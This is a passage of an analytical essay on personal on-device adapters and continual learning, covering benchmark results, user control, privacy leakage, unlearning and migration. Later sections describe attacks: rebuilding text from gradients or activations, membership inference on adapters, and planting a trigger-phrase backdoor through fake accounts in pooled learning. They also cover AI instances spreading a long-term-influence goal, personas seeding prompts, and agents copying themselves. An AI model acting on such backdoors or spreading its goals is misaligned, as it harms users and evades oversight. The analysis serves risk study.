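To see whether training on one person's history helps further, Geyko and colleagues selected the users with the longest histories, about 100 users for most tasks. They trained a personal adapter on each user's older records and tested it on the most recent ones. The comparison model had the same task adapter but no personal one, and both models had one retrieved record in the prompt.

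The gain was large only for movie tagging, where accuracy rose from 36.1% to 48.8%, or 12.7 points. This average counts every test question equally, so people with many questions dominate it. If a person has n questions and gains d points, and there are U people, the gain can be averaged in two ways:

over questions: Σ nd / Σ n

over people: Σ d / U

The gain averaged over people was only 3.0 points, because the largest gains went to the few people with the most records. When Geyko and colleagues repeated the experiment on the phone, the average was 2.7 points. The eight people with 100 or more records gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. Those eight account for about half of the combined gain, and the other 92 gained about 1.5 points on average. The median history had 36 records, so a typical user in this test gained little from training.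 People who tag hundreds of films may also tag them more consistently, so the number of records may not be the only reason for the difference.

Some of the gain could have come from extra practice at tagging rather than from knowledge of the user. Geyko and colleagues checked this by training each person's adapter on somebody else's history. Over all questions, this added 1.2 points, compared with 12.7 for the user's own history, so most of the gain depended on whose history was used. Averaged over people, somebody else's history added 1.0 point and the user's own added 3.0, so general practice may explain about a third of the gain for a typical user.

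The personal adapter made little difference on the other tasks. News categorization improved from 80.5% to 81.1%, and the headline score rose from 15.8 to 15.9. The remaining four tasks had only about one test question per person, too few to detect small effects. For example, the average error in predicted ratings fell from 0.223 to 0.205 stars, a total of two stars over roughly 110 reviews. Results on tweets and scholarly titles got slightly worse.

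For movie tagging, adapters trained on the phone were about as accurate as those trained on a server (48.6% versus 48.8%). The two sets gave different answers to 7.8% of the questions, but neither was clearly better.

Stronger retrieval might have narrowed the gap. In the earlier comparison, placing four records in the prompt added 8 points to the movie-tagging adapter's score, but here both models had only one record. A one-line note listing the user's favourite tags might also have captured part of the habit that the personal adapter learned. The experiment tested neither, so the 12.7-point gain is over a model with weak retrieval and no notes.

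### When the owner's habits change

A person's habits can change while the old records still outnumber the new ones. Kim and Kim (2026) studied this in *SPRInG*, using the histories of 100 researchers and 100 product reviewers, each divided into five consecutive periods. The model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, started with a rank-8 adapter trained on the first period and received four further updates. After each update, it had to generate abstracts or reviews that the person had written at the end of that period. The people did change, with the last period differing from the first by 1.9 to 7.1 times as much, depending on the measure, as random samples of one person's writing differed from each other.

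SPRInG trains on only 30% of the new records. It selects them with this score:

S = −log(p_adapted / p_base) + log p_base

Here p_base and p_adapted are the model's probabilities for the person's real text without and with the current adapter, and the logarithms are averages per token. The first term is high when the adapter makes the text less likely, which suggests that the person has changed. The second term excludes garbled text. If the log-probability is −2.0 without the adapter and −2.5 with it, the score is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5. If the adapter already predicts the text well, raising the log-probability from −2.0 to −1.5, the score is −2.5. Gibberish at −6.0 without the adapter and −6.5 with it scores −5.5, so it stays out of the training set even though the adapter predicts it badly.

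The system stores up to 50 records that the updated adapter still predicts badly, so that it can retrieve them later. When the model writes, it computes the probabilities for the next token twice, once from the request alone and once with up to two stored records in the prompt, and averages the two results. It skips the second calculation if no stored record is similar enough to the request.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores from 0 to 100, averaged over the four updates.

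| Method | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Retrieval from the current period | 30.1 | 27.6 |
| Adapter updated on all records | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| Adapter updated on a random 30% | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| Adapter updated on the 30% with the highest scores | 32.4 | 31.3 |
| CAMA, an earlier replay method | 33.7 | 31.2 |
| SPRInG (selected updates and retrieval) | 35.0 | 32.6 |

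Updating the adapter on all the data hurt its performance on abstracts. Its score fell from 31.9 after the first update to 28.2 after the fourth, below the base model's 29.8. Training on a random 30% of the data avoided part of this decline, so some of SPRInG's advantage comes from training on less data. Choosing the data by selection score instead of at random added another 1.2 points for abstracts and almost nothing for reviews.

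Plain retrieval didn't help with abstracts and made reviews worse, probably because a person's old reviews are often about unrelated products. SPRInG's more careful retrieval helped with both. It raised the selectively trained adapter's score on abstracts by 2.6 points, slightly more than the adapter had added to the base model. For reviews, the adapter added 1.1 points and retrieval another 1.3, although only 41% of the requests used any stored records.

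The adapter and retrieval therefore seem to complement each other, as they did in LaMP. But Kim and Kim's breakdown doesn't include a version with the same careful retrieval but without the adapter, so it doesn't show how much training adds once retrieval works well. Averaging the two predictions also takes up to twice as much computation per token, so a phone's owner would notice the model writing more slowly.

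### Comparisons that are still missing

SPRInG tested four updates, far fewer than months of daily updates would involve, and it used recorded histories, so no user reacted to the results. The three-month student trial by Geng and colleagues didn't compare training with saved notes.

The tests also cover only part of what people want from an assistant. Each has one recorded answer, such as the tag a person chose or the review they wrote. ROUGE scores a draft by the words it shares with that answer, so a draft that sounds exactly like the user scores badly if it makes the same point in different words. The benchmark Kim and Kim used includes an email task, the closest to everyday phone use, but they left it out because access to the data is restricted.

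Patel's claim about new skills has not been tested on phones. LaMP and SPRInG measure how well a model imitates a person's choices and wording, not whether it can learn a new skill. A fair test would give two groups of people the same language model on their phones, with well-kept notes and careful retrieval, and add a personal adapter for only one group. The tasks would include something absent from the model's original training, such as an employer's in-house procedure. Over several months, the owners would rate the help they got without knowing which version they had.

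## What user control over a learning model requires

The fourth premise of the argument for local learning is that training on the device gives the user control. That depends on what the user can do before and after training. A phone could update an adapter every night without sending anything to a server, and its user might still be unable to choose the training records, copy the adapter, or remove what it learned from one message.

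### Six powers

In the rest of this discussion, user control means the power:

1. to keep the records private, along with anything from which somebody could reconstruct them;
2. to decide what the model learns, which includes choosing the records, choosing what counts as a good answer, and refusing;
3. to hold the trained weights and copy them;
4. to inspect the result and test it;
5. to undo an update, or delete what the model learned from a particular record;
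6. to carry what the model learned over to another base model.

Training on the owner's device resolves most of the privacy concerns. It also lets the owner hold and delete the weights, because the files are on the owner's hardware, though an operating system can block access to them. It has little effect on the other three powers.

Two phones could both train locally and keep their records equally private, yet only one might let its owner decide what the model learns. That phone lists the owner's conversations and trains only on those the owner picks. The other trains on everything its owner types, including drafts never sent, and counts a suggestion as good if it keeps the owner in the app for longer. The operating system can also restrict when training happens, as Apple's rules on background work do.

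An owner can inspect an adapter mostly by testing it, since nobody can tell what it has learned by reading its 17 million numbers. If the software allows it, the owner can run the same prompts with the adapter on and off and compare the answers.

Most people will never copy an adapter or run such a test, and I think a provider's clearly labelled delete button may be more useful to them day to day than a folder of files on a laptop. But the powers in this definition still matter to them, because independent developers can build good tools for copying, testing and deleting only if owners have access to the weights.

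### What gradients and activations reveal

In federated learning, the records stay on the device, but the gradients that the device sends to the provider can be enough to reconstruct them. The formula for the gradient of a layer's weights explains why:

g_W = g_y xᵀ

Each row of this matrix is the layer's input x multiplied by one number from g_y. If x = (1, 0, 2) and g_y = (0.5, −0.3), the rows are (0.5, 0, 1) and (−0.3, 0, −0.6). Anyone who sees either row can work out that the inputs were in the ratio 1 : 0 : 2.

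A real gradient is the sum of such matrices over all the tokens in an example, and usually over many examples, so an attacker has to separate them. LoRA makes this harder but not impossible. The gradient for the thin matrix A is Bᵀg_y xᵀ, so its rows are still mixtures of the inputs. A rank-8 adapter has only eight such rows in each A matrix, but they could still reveal a short message.

Adding noise to the gradients, or combining them in a protected environment, improves privacy but doesn't give participants any of the other powers. Removing one person's influence can require retraining the shared model.

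In *MobiLLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the device runs the forward pass through a fixed base model and sends compressed activations to a server. The server trains small adapters that run alongside the base model, so the device never runs a backward pass. In tests on laptops without a graphics processor and on a small NVIDIA computer, *MobiLLM* achieved up to four times lower memory use and 2.3 times faster convergence than the best existing methods.

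Li and colleagues write that the data never leaves the device, which is true of the text itself, but a server with the same base model could try to reconstruct the text from the activations. In most language models, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The server could therefore try every token in the vocabulary in first position, keep the one whose activations match, and move on to the second. With Qwen3's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, a 100-token message would take at most about 15 million trials of one token each, which is not much work for a data centre. Compression would make the matches less exact, but I doubt it would hide the text reliably.

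The risk depends on who runs the server. If the server is the owner's desktop computer at home, the activations leave the phone but don't reach anyone else.

### Who holds the weights

A provider can also keep a separate personal adapter for each customer. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026), a design from Microsoft AI, gives each user a folder of 2 to 5 MB. The folder contains a rank-4 adapter, a setting for which of the provider's four shared task adapters to favor, and steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the model's activations to change its style. The provider never trains the shared weights on anyone's personal data. This keeps users separate from one another, but the provider still has access to their records because it needs them to build the folders. Users can ask the provider to delete their folders, but they have to trust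 that it does.

Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, trains open-weight models in the cloud. Customers choose the data and the training method and can download the trained weights. They give up some privacy by sending their data to the company, but otherwise they have almost as much control as someone who trains at home, because the downloaded weights run on any computer with enough memory.

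With a personal adapter on a phone maker's closed model, the user's records can stay private, but the adapter is useless without the base model, which only the phone maker supplies. The phone maker also decides whether apps may train or load adapters.

Apple's withdrawal of adapters with iOS 27 shows how quickly such permission can end. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) had presented them as a feature of a new framework for apps. Even while adapters were allowed, developers needed an entitlement from Apple to release one and had to train a separate adapter for each version of the toolkit. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates* (2026), the system's base model changed with iOS 26.4 and again with iOS 27. A personal adapter for that model would have needed replacing after the first update and could not have run after the second.

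An app can avoid this by using its own open model, which it can keep through a system update. According to the same change log, apps have been able to use other on-device models through Apple's framework since June 2026, including open ones that run in MLX.

An open-weight model on a laptop gives its owner the most control, but a laboratory still decided what the base model learned before the owner downloaded it.

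| | Keep records private | Decide what is learned | Hold and copy weights | Test the result | Delete learning | Carry it to a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Partly; gradients can reveal them | Only whether to take part | At most a copy of the shared model | Outputs only, unless the provider shares the weights | Not without retraining the shared model | No personal part to carry |
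| MobiLLM with someone else's server | Partly; activations can reveal them | Mostly | If the server returns the adapter | If the server returns the adapter | Server's copy on trust | If the server returns the adapter |
| Personal adapter hosted by a provider | No | As far as the provider allows | No | Outputs only | On request, on trust | If the provider does it |
| Tinker | Not from the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own copy yes, company's copy on trust | Yes, by training again |
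| Local adapter on a closed phone model | Yes | As far as the phone maker allows | The adapter at most | As far as the phone maker allows | Yes, if the system gives access | Only with the phone maker's help |
| Local adapter on an open-weight laptop model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by training again |

Tinker trains models in a data centre, but it still gives users more of these powers than local training on a closed phone model does. Where the computation happens matters most for privacy, while the other powers depend more on who owns the base model and what the software permits.

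### What a stolen adapter reveals

Local training keeps records private only as long as nobody copies the adapter. When personal data affects the shared weights of a large model, an attacker has to extract the data from those weights. A separate personal adapter concentrates the data in one place, and Schneider and colleagues point out that a thief need only copy a single folder. If the base model is open, the thief can then run the adapter on another computer. The researchers therefore consider encryption and access controls necessary.

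A thief who can read everything on a phone can read the messages too, so the adapter adds little risk then. It adds more risk when the owner has deleted the messages, or when the adapter ends up somewhere less secure, such as an online backup.

Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, measured how much an adapter gives away through membership inference. In this attack, someone who already has a text, such as a medical letter, tries to find out whether the adapter was trained on it. One simple score compares the loss on the text with and without the adapter:

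score = L_base − L_adapted

The more the adapter lowers the base model's loss on a text, the more likely it is that the text was in the training data. An attacker needs only the adapter and the public base model to measure this.

The measure of success was AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Ran and colleagues trained adapters for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on 8,000 to 10,000 news articles, chatbot conversations or medical exam questions. After three passes over the data, the best attacks reached 0.72 to 0.78. On the medical questions, comparison with the base model raised the best attack's AUC from 0.69 to 0.78. After ten passes, the best attacks came close to 1.

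The complete iPhone runs also made three passes, but over hundreds of records instead of thousands. Replay adds passes, so a phone that often revisits old messages could train on each more than ten times. No one has measured the AUC for a personal adapter after months of such training.

Membership inference confirms a guess about a text but doesn't produce the text. In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) give evidence that adapters can also store wording. They trained separate adapters on pages from 21 websites, with ten passes each, and tested how well a model could predict the second half of a page from the first. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. With Mistral-7B, perplexity was 1.9 when the system could choose among all the adapters and 28.2 when it could not use the one trained on that page's website.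 At 1.9, someone who knows how a document begins could probably get the model to write much of the rest.

Some simple changes to training offer protection. In tests by Ran and colleagues, dropout, which switches off a random part of the network in each training step, lowered the AUC of the best attack by up to 0.15, with little loss in quality even at a rate of 95%. Attaching the adapter to fewer matrices also helped. For the news articles, adapting one type of matrix in each block instead of every type lowered the AUC from 0.77 to 0.59, while perplexity on new articles rose only from 1.098 to 1.110.

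An owner could use the same attack to test whether an adapter still shows traces of a deleted message. At an AUC of 0.78, the result for a single message would often be wrong.

### Deleting what the model learned

Because the base model stays fixed, an owner can remove everything a personal adapter learned by deleting the file and its copies.

Schneider and colleagues check this by running the model without a user's folder before deleting the folder. They compare token frequencies in its answers with those in saved answers from the unpersonalized model. The check passes if the KL divergence between the two is at most about twice the normal variation among the unpersonalized model's own answers. With four invented users, 82% of the checks passed on Phi-3.5-mini and 89% on Llama 3.1 8B.

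The failures came from random variation in the answers, not from remaining personal data, because both sets of answers came from the same weights. With a limit of three times the normal variation, 97% and 99% would have passed. But a pass doesn't prove that all personal data is gone, because the check can't detect a backup of the folder, or chat logs from which the provider could train the adapter again.

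Removing one record from an adapter is much harder. Suppose the two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting starts at (0, 0). A record with input (1, 0) and target 1 moves the weights to (1, 0). A second record, with input (0.8, 0.6) and target 0, moves them to (0.36, −0.48). If the owner then deletes the first record and the phone subtracts the change from that record, the weights become (−0.64, −0.48). The model's answer to the remaining record is now −0.8 instead of 0.

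If the deleted record had never existed, the weights would still be (0, 0) and the answer would be right. Training on the remaining record changed the weights only because it corrected a side effect of the deleted one. In a real adapter, thousands of later training steps depend on earlier ones in this way.

The exact way to remove a record's influence is to restore a copy of the adapter from before the record and repeat all the later training without it. At 2,700 tokens a day and the iPhone's speed in long runs, removing a six-month-old message would take about 4.6 hours. The phone would also have to delete every later copy of the adapter, since those copies were also trained on the message. Saving a 35 MB adapter daily takes up 12.8 GB a year. Monthly copies take up 420 MB, but the phone may have to repeat up to an extra month of training.

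AdapterSwap shortens the retraining by dividing the data among many adapters. For each request, a small program picks the adapter whose documents look most relevant. To remove a document, the system retrains only the adapter that learned from it. In tests by Fleshman and colleagues, the models then became much worse at completing the removed documents. With one adapter per month of messages, a phone could remove any message in about 45 minutes.

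The program can pick the wrong adapter. It picked the right one 69 to 81% of the time, depending on the base model, when the adapters were trained on text from 21 very different websites. Someone's emails from March and April are much harder to tell apart. Combining adapters did not solve the problem, because using the best two instead of one raised Mistral's perplexity from 1.9 to 34.8.

*Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs* (Grimes, Kuo and colleagues) describes an adapter that confines what it learns from each document to a small set of weights, so it can drop any combination of documents at once, even for a single request. The paper reports strong results on TOFU, a test of whether models can unlearn facts about invented authors. The method would suit personal records well if it also works on a phone and with records that overlap as much as one person's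 messages do.

Other people may also want something deleted from the owner's model, so user control can conflict with their rights over their data. A phone's messages include what friends and colleagues wrote, and a base model may contain private or copyrighted text that its provider has to remove. In *ZK-APEX*, Maheri and Haddadi consider a provider whose model runs on many devices and learns from each user's private data. Users might ignore a deletion request or falsely claim to have complied, so the provider needs a way to verify the deletion without seeing the private weights. An owner with complete control over the weights could refuse both the deletion and the check.

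### Carrying a personal adapter to a new base model

When the vendor replaces the base model, the owner can lose everything the adapter learned. Chen and colleagues' system, Heirloom, is the most direct test of whether a phone can prevent this. They studied three upgrades to new generations of a base model. In the smallest, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, the number of layers fell from 28 to 24, the vocabulary grew by 63%, and most of the attention layers no longer had the matrices the old adapter was attached to.

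The main task was to predict which of 15 tags a person would give a film. The 19 participants had each tagged between 92 and 251 films. Personal adapters were trained on three quarters of each person's films and tested on the rest. Before the upgrades, the personal models were right 54 to 59% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each option gained or lost.

| After the upgrade | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
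|---|---|---|---|
| New task adapter only | −15.4 | −12.1 | −13.7 |
| New task adapter, with eight of the person's tagged films in the prompt | −15.0 | −9.1 | −6.2 |
| Retraining on films and tags | +2.4 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Heirloom, films kept but not tags | +1.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Heirloom, public film descriptions | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.9 |

The upgrades cost 12 to 15 points when personalization was lost, and retraining recovered all of it. But retraining needs the person's tags, and an app may not have kept them. Heirloom uses the old personal model as a teacher instead, a technique called distillation. The phone runs the old model on each stored film description and turns its scores z into a probability for each tag:

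p(tag) = exp z(tag) / Σ exp z(other tags and this one)

The phone saves these probabilities, which take up less than 4 KB for 128 films. It then unloads the old base model, loads the new one, and trains a new adapter until its probabilities are close to the saved ones. The two base models never have to be in memory together, and they don't need the same vocabulary, because the comparison is between tags.

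The old model's probabilities contain more information than its top tag. If it gives a film 60% for "dark comedy" and 30% for "violence", the new adapter learns that both are plausible for this person. Adapters trained on the full set of probabilities were 1.8 to 3.3 points more accurate than those trained on the top tag alone.

With stored films, Heirloom's accuracy came within 1.7 points of retraining on all three upgrades. To check that this accuracy came from knowledge of the person, Chen and colleagues repeated the process with an old model that had only the general task adapter. Accuracy was then 11 to 15 points below that of the old personal model, so the result depended on the personal adapter.

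Heirloom works so well partly because the old model still reproduces most of the tags it trained on. Deleting the tags from the phone therefore does not delete what the adapter learned from them, and Heirloom transfers it to the next adapter. An owner who wants something removed from the model has to remove it before the migration.

If an update changes the base model's weights but not its structure, the old adapter still loads, which could make it seem that nothing is wrong. When Chen and colleagues copied adapters across an update of this kind to Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and the model failed 23% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Heirloom lost only 0.8 points on the same update.

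Results on other tasks were more mixed. For product ratings, using 128 of each person's 450 stored reviews left accuracy 0.9 points below the old model's, while using all 450 raised it to 0.7 points above. For headlines, Heirloom roughly preserved the old model's quality, but retraining on the headlines people had written produced better results than the old model. An owner who keeps sent emails could likewise retrain on them, because each email already contains the wording the model should learn. Distillation is more useful for choices that an app doesn't store, such as tags.

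For a person with 83 stored films, migration to the 4-billion-weight model took 38 minutes and 20% of the battery on a OnePlus 15, an Android phone, with a fan cooling it. Retraining with the tags took about 10 minutes and 5% of the battery, mainly because it made two passes over the films instead of eight. When no films were stored, Heirloom needed 512 public descriptions, which took about two hours and an estimated 60% of the battery.

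These histories are small. At the measured speed, the 83 films come to about 12,000 tokens, while a year of messages at 2,700 tokens a day is more than 80 times that. Migrating the full year of messages the same way would take about two days of computing, so a phone would have to use a sample.

Heirloom also needs a task adapter for the new base model, and it needs the old base model until the phone has saved the old model's predictions. On a closed phone system, the vendor controls both. If an update erases the old base model before then, the personal adapter can no longer be used. With an open-weight model, the owner can keep the old base model for as long as necessary, which takes about 1.7 GB of storage for 3 billion weights.

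Chen and colleagues tested one upgrade at a time. Over several upgrades, small losses could add up, and each new adapter learns some of the old model's mistakes. An owner who has kept the original records can avoid this by retraining from them.

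## Whether local learning would limit concentration, lock-in and spreading failures

The fifth premise of the argument for local learning is that user control reduces the risks of central learning. Most of these risks come from pooled learning. The company that runs the shared model might pull further ahead of its competitors, its customers might find it too hard to leave, and one user's bad influence on the model might affect everyone else.

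No major chatbot is known to learn continually in this way, and none trains personal weights on people's own devices, so nobody can compare the two in practice. Both sides have only forecasts and arguments, though simple arithmetic can test a few of them.

### How use could widen a company's lead

*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in August 2026, describes a loop. The company with the best model attracts the most users, who give the model the most complicated and useful work. The model learns from their feedback and improves further. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi quotes an earlier and stronger version of this claim, that merging the job experience of all copies of a model could set off an intelligence explosion (runaway growth in AI capability) even if nobody found better algorithms.

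The loop would also reward companies for releasing models early. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Patel argues that if models learned mainly from use, a competitor with a slightly worse model could use those four months to catch up.

Whether the lead keeps growing depends on how quickly the benefit of extra use falls. Suppose a model gains one point of quality each time its total number of sessions doubles, and the leader always has twice as many sessions as its rival. The leader then stays one point ahead unless it draws users away from the rival, which would widen the gap. If every million sessions instead adds the same amount of quality, the gap grows daily even when nobody switches. Patel gives no data showing which case is closer to the truth.

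A session that trains only an adapter on the user's laptop adds nothing to the company's model. But the company has millions of users, so one person who opts out hardly slows it, and that person loses whatever the company offers in return for training on their sessions. Patel expects AI companies to subsidize customers who let the model train on their work, much as Google gives search away, and perhaps to keep the best models from customers who refuse. Local learning would weaken the loop only if a great many people used it, for example because phone makers made it the default.

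Local learning also can't replace training on many people's pooled data. In the LaMP tests, adapters trained on other people's records improved results on most tasks far more than adapters trained on the user's own. If the same holds for harder tasks, an assistant that learns only locally will be well adapted to its user but lack skills that the leading model learned from millions of other people.

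Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind Tinker, doubts that one central model can absorb people's local knowledge. Its July 2026 statement, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that a central planner can't collect knowledge like a chef's or shopkeeper's, which is local, always changing and hard to put into words. The company argues that a centralized AI would face the same difficulty, except in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nobody holds hidden knowledge. The argument works well against today's frozen models but is weaker against continual learning, because a model that helps in the shop every day collects the knowledge where people use it. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells tools for training separate models.

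### The cost of leaving a model that knows its user

At present, a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Patel expects this to end once models learn on the job. Changing provider would then be like firing an employee with months of experience in the organization and training a new one, and the provider could raise its prices. Cloud companies already earn high margins because their customers find it slow and expensive to move. Patel thinks businesses will foresee this lock-in, but many may accept it if the only alternative is a model that never improves.

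With local learning, the user holds the adapter, so no provider can threaten to take it away. But the adapter is tied to its base model, and even Heirloom needs that model to transfer it. The original records are therefore more useful than the adapter to someone who wants to leave.

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) bases its design on this. Every command, document, question and answer goes into an append-only log, and the owner can train a new model on it at any time. Switching would be easy, since a phone could retrain on a year of records in about nine hours. Local training would be a poor remedy for lock-in if the phone kept the adapter but deleted the records. It also isn't the only remedy, because a company could make leaving nearly as easy by letting customers download a complete log, including their corrections.

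Local learning could also move the lock-in from the AI company to the phone maker. This is an inference from how phones work now, because neither Apple nor Google says that it offers personal adapters. If an owner spent three years training the model built into an iPhone, the resulting adapter would be useless on an Android phone, which has a different base model. People who change phones already have to move their apps, photos and messages, and they would also lose their trained assistant. The phone maker would have little reason to make the transfer easy.

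An app with an open-weight model avoids most of this. The same base model can run on both kinds of phone, so the adapter's matrices fit the model on either one. The two systems may round the base weights differently when they compress them, which could make the adapter slightly less accurate after the move. The app also still needs the phone maker's permission to run and to train.

### Content that one user plants for everyone

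Patel asks how a company that merges learning from all its users would stop some of them from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. An attacker might teach a coding model to leave a security hole in any project that contains a certain file name. Patel leaves the question open and reports no experiment.

Averaging alone offers little protection against an attacker. Suppose a million devices take part in federated learning, and the provider averages their updates. If it accepts updates of any size, one attacker can multiply an update by a million, and averaging only returns it to its original size. Capping the length of each update at 1 prevents this. An attacker with 1,000 fake accounts can then move the shared weights by at most 0.001 in each round. Suppose the attacker uses these accounts to train the model to respond to a trigger phrase that nobody else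 writes. Other users' examples counteract changes that affect common requests, but they do little to reverse changes that affect only the trigger phrase. After 1,000 rounds, the attacker may have moved the weights by a full 1.

If the provider trains on conversations instead, the attacker can't choose the size of an update but can still hold many conversations. The LessWrong post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that filtering is harder here than in today's fine-tuning services, which can check a customer's entire dataset before training. An attacker could feed a continually learning model one harmless-looking example at a time.

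When every device trains its own adapter, a planted example affects only the device that trains on it. An attacker who wants to reach a million people has to put the example on a million devices, but a mass email does this in minutes. If the phones train on incoming mail and share a base model, the email may affect many of them in the same way. A provider that sees all the traffic might notice the pattern, which isn't visible on a single phone because it receives only one of the emails.

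The protection therefore depends on what the phone trains on. A phone that learns only from text its owner wrote or approved would never train on the email. Pooled learning can't use this rule as easily, because the attacker is one of the users whose text is accepted for training. Gwern also speculates that a model trained to act as one particular person would be harder to hijack through its prompt, because it would respond to an email as its owner would and wouldn't follow a stranger's instruction just because it was strongly worded. Nobody has shown this for a small model with an adapter, and neither measure helps if someone has planted a backdoor in the base model, which every device shares.

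### Values and errors that spread between models

Bad habits could also spread without an attacker. The LessWrong post compares a model that learns on the job to employees who do the same. People who earn more by billing more hours can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. A model that learns from jobs like these may pick up the same habits, and pooled learning would spread them to users with completely different jobs.

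Today, one running copy of a model, called an instance, has few ways to influence another, and most of them depend on people to carry the message. The post describes chatbot personas that have persuaded users to publish "seed prompts", which bring out the same persona in other people's chats. Shared memories or shared weight updates would let instances influence each other without human help. This is already possible on a small scale in Claude Code, where several instances working on one task can read the same file of notes.

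In the argument the post summarizes, Alex Mallen expects some values to spread more readily than others. An instance with the goal of long-term influence has a reason to pass that goal on to later instances, while one whose only goal is to finish its task does not. If Mallen is right, sharing would favour the values that people should worry about most.

Separate personal models share neither weights nor notes, so failures cannot spread directly from one to another. They can still spread more slowly through ordinary messages. The owner's inbox contains emails that other people's assistants wrote, and a model trained on them learns a little from those assistants. The owner's sent mail may also include drafts from the phone's own model, so training on it can strengthen habits that came from the model rather than the owner. The phone could reduce this by giving more weight to sentences that the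 owner changed.

How easily learning spreads also depends on its form. The LessWrong sequence generally favors notes over weight updates because people can read them, but it acknowledges one disadvantage. An AI agent whose learning is all in text files can start another agent like itself by copying them, which is much easier than stealing a large model's weights. A personal adapter lies in between, because it is easy to copy but needs the right base model.

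Patel expects AI systems to become more varied when they learn from different experience. He counts fewer than five prominent systems now and thinks they are similar because their training data was similar. More variety could prevent a fault from affecting everyone at once, but adapters trained on small personal histories probably won't add much. In the LaMP tests, training on personal histories barely changed the results on most tasks, which suggests that models with the same base would still share most of the base model's mistakes.

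Separation also slows repairs. If a shared model learns a bad behavior, the company can correct it for everyone with one update. The LessWrong post lists faster retraining after failures among the possible benefits of continual learning. A correction to the base model would reach personal models too, but each adapter might partly undo it, so someone would have to test for that on every device.

### Who benefits from what a person's work taught the model

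Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, argues that when an employer replaces a worker with an AI system, the money that paid the worker goes to the company that provides the AI. Pooled learning could make this worse, because the provider might have learned the job from the worker.

Thinking Machines similarly argues that a laboratory that sells one model to every business customer gains by absorbing whatever makes each customer distinct. The company also cites *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, which warns that governments and companies would lose a reason to care about people's needs if they no longer depended on people's work.

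Raffel, a computer scientist, proposes that each person have a model of their own. His "Colin model" would write in his voice, know his tastes and help him specifically. If other people could use it only by working with him, the model would make him more valuable instead of replacing him. Raffel says this was roughly the original mission of Workshop Labs, which Thinking Machines has since bought, and he isn't sure whether the team still works on it. His essay is dated June 2025 but discusses models from 2026, so he has apparently updated it.

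Raffel doesn't claim that running a model locally would protect jobs by itself. An employer who can give the work to a cheap AI has little reason to keep a worker just for having a local model. The personal model has to offer something the employer can't get elsewhere.

For many skills, it will be hard for workers to benefit from withholding their records. Suppose 1,000 translators work in the same language, and ten of them sell their records to an AI company. If those records are enough to teach the company's model to translate, the other 990 gain almost nothing by keeping theirs. Withholding works better for things only one person can supply, such as a consultant's knowledge of particular clients. It would do less for a well-known columnist with a distinctive voice, because anyone can already train on published columns.

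It is also unclear who would own the model. Much of what people know about their jobs ends up in documents on an employer's laptop. Thinking Machines writes about individuals, but in its business case organizations own the models and adapt them to their goals. A company that trained its own model on its employees' work would depend less on an AI provider. But its employees might lose bargaining power, because the company could keep the model after they left.

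Gwern raises speed as a further difficulty. One programmer checking the work of ten AI instances will be worth less to a company than thousands of instances that need no checking, so the company will want to remove the programmer. His solution is a model that imitates its owner well enough to act alone most of the time and needs its owner to answer only a few hard questions a day. That makes theft a much bigger problem, since a thief who copied the model could get most of the owner's work without paying for it. Raffel also says his proposal requires a way to prevent the theft of personal models.

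### Why serving one person is expensive, and when it matters

The main economic objection to personal weights is that they make it harder to batch requests from different people. To produce a token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory and multiply by them. Reading the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic for one request, so a server reads them once for a whole batch.

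Patel estimates that a server needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to make full use of its processors with DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model. The penalty for a single user is smaller than 2,400 because the model is sparse, which means that each token uses only some of the weights. For DeepSeek V3 that is 37 billion out of 671 billion, or about one in 18. In the time it takes to read all the weights once, the server can produce 2,400 tokens for a full batch. For one user, it could read the necessary eighteenth 18 times and produce 18 tokens:

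2,400 / 18 ≈ 130

This is consistent with Patel's estimate of a penalty of 100 times or more. He concludes that a large company could afford its own constantly updated copy of a model, because its employees and software would send enough requests to fill the batches, but that an individual could not.

Adapters avoid most of this penalty, because the server can still share the base model. For user *i*, a layer computes:

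yᵢ = Wxᵢ + BᵢAᵢxᵢ

Everybody shares the large matrix W, so the server reads it once per batch and reads only the thin matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ separately for each person. The table shows the effect for the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which takes 3.4 GB at 16 bits per weight, and its 35 MB adapter.

| How the server runs the model | Weights read per token (MB) |
|---|---|
| One user with a completely separate model | 3,400 |
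| 100 users, each with a personal adapter | 69 |
| 100 users sharing one model without adapters | 34 |

Personal adapters require reading twice as much data as a fully shared model, but still about 50 times less than separate models. Rank-4 adapters instead of rank-16 would reduce the amount from 69 to about 43 MB. The calculation leaves out the memory each conversation needs for its own text, which batching can't share.

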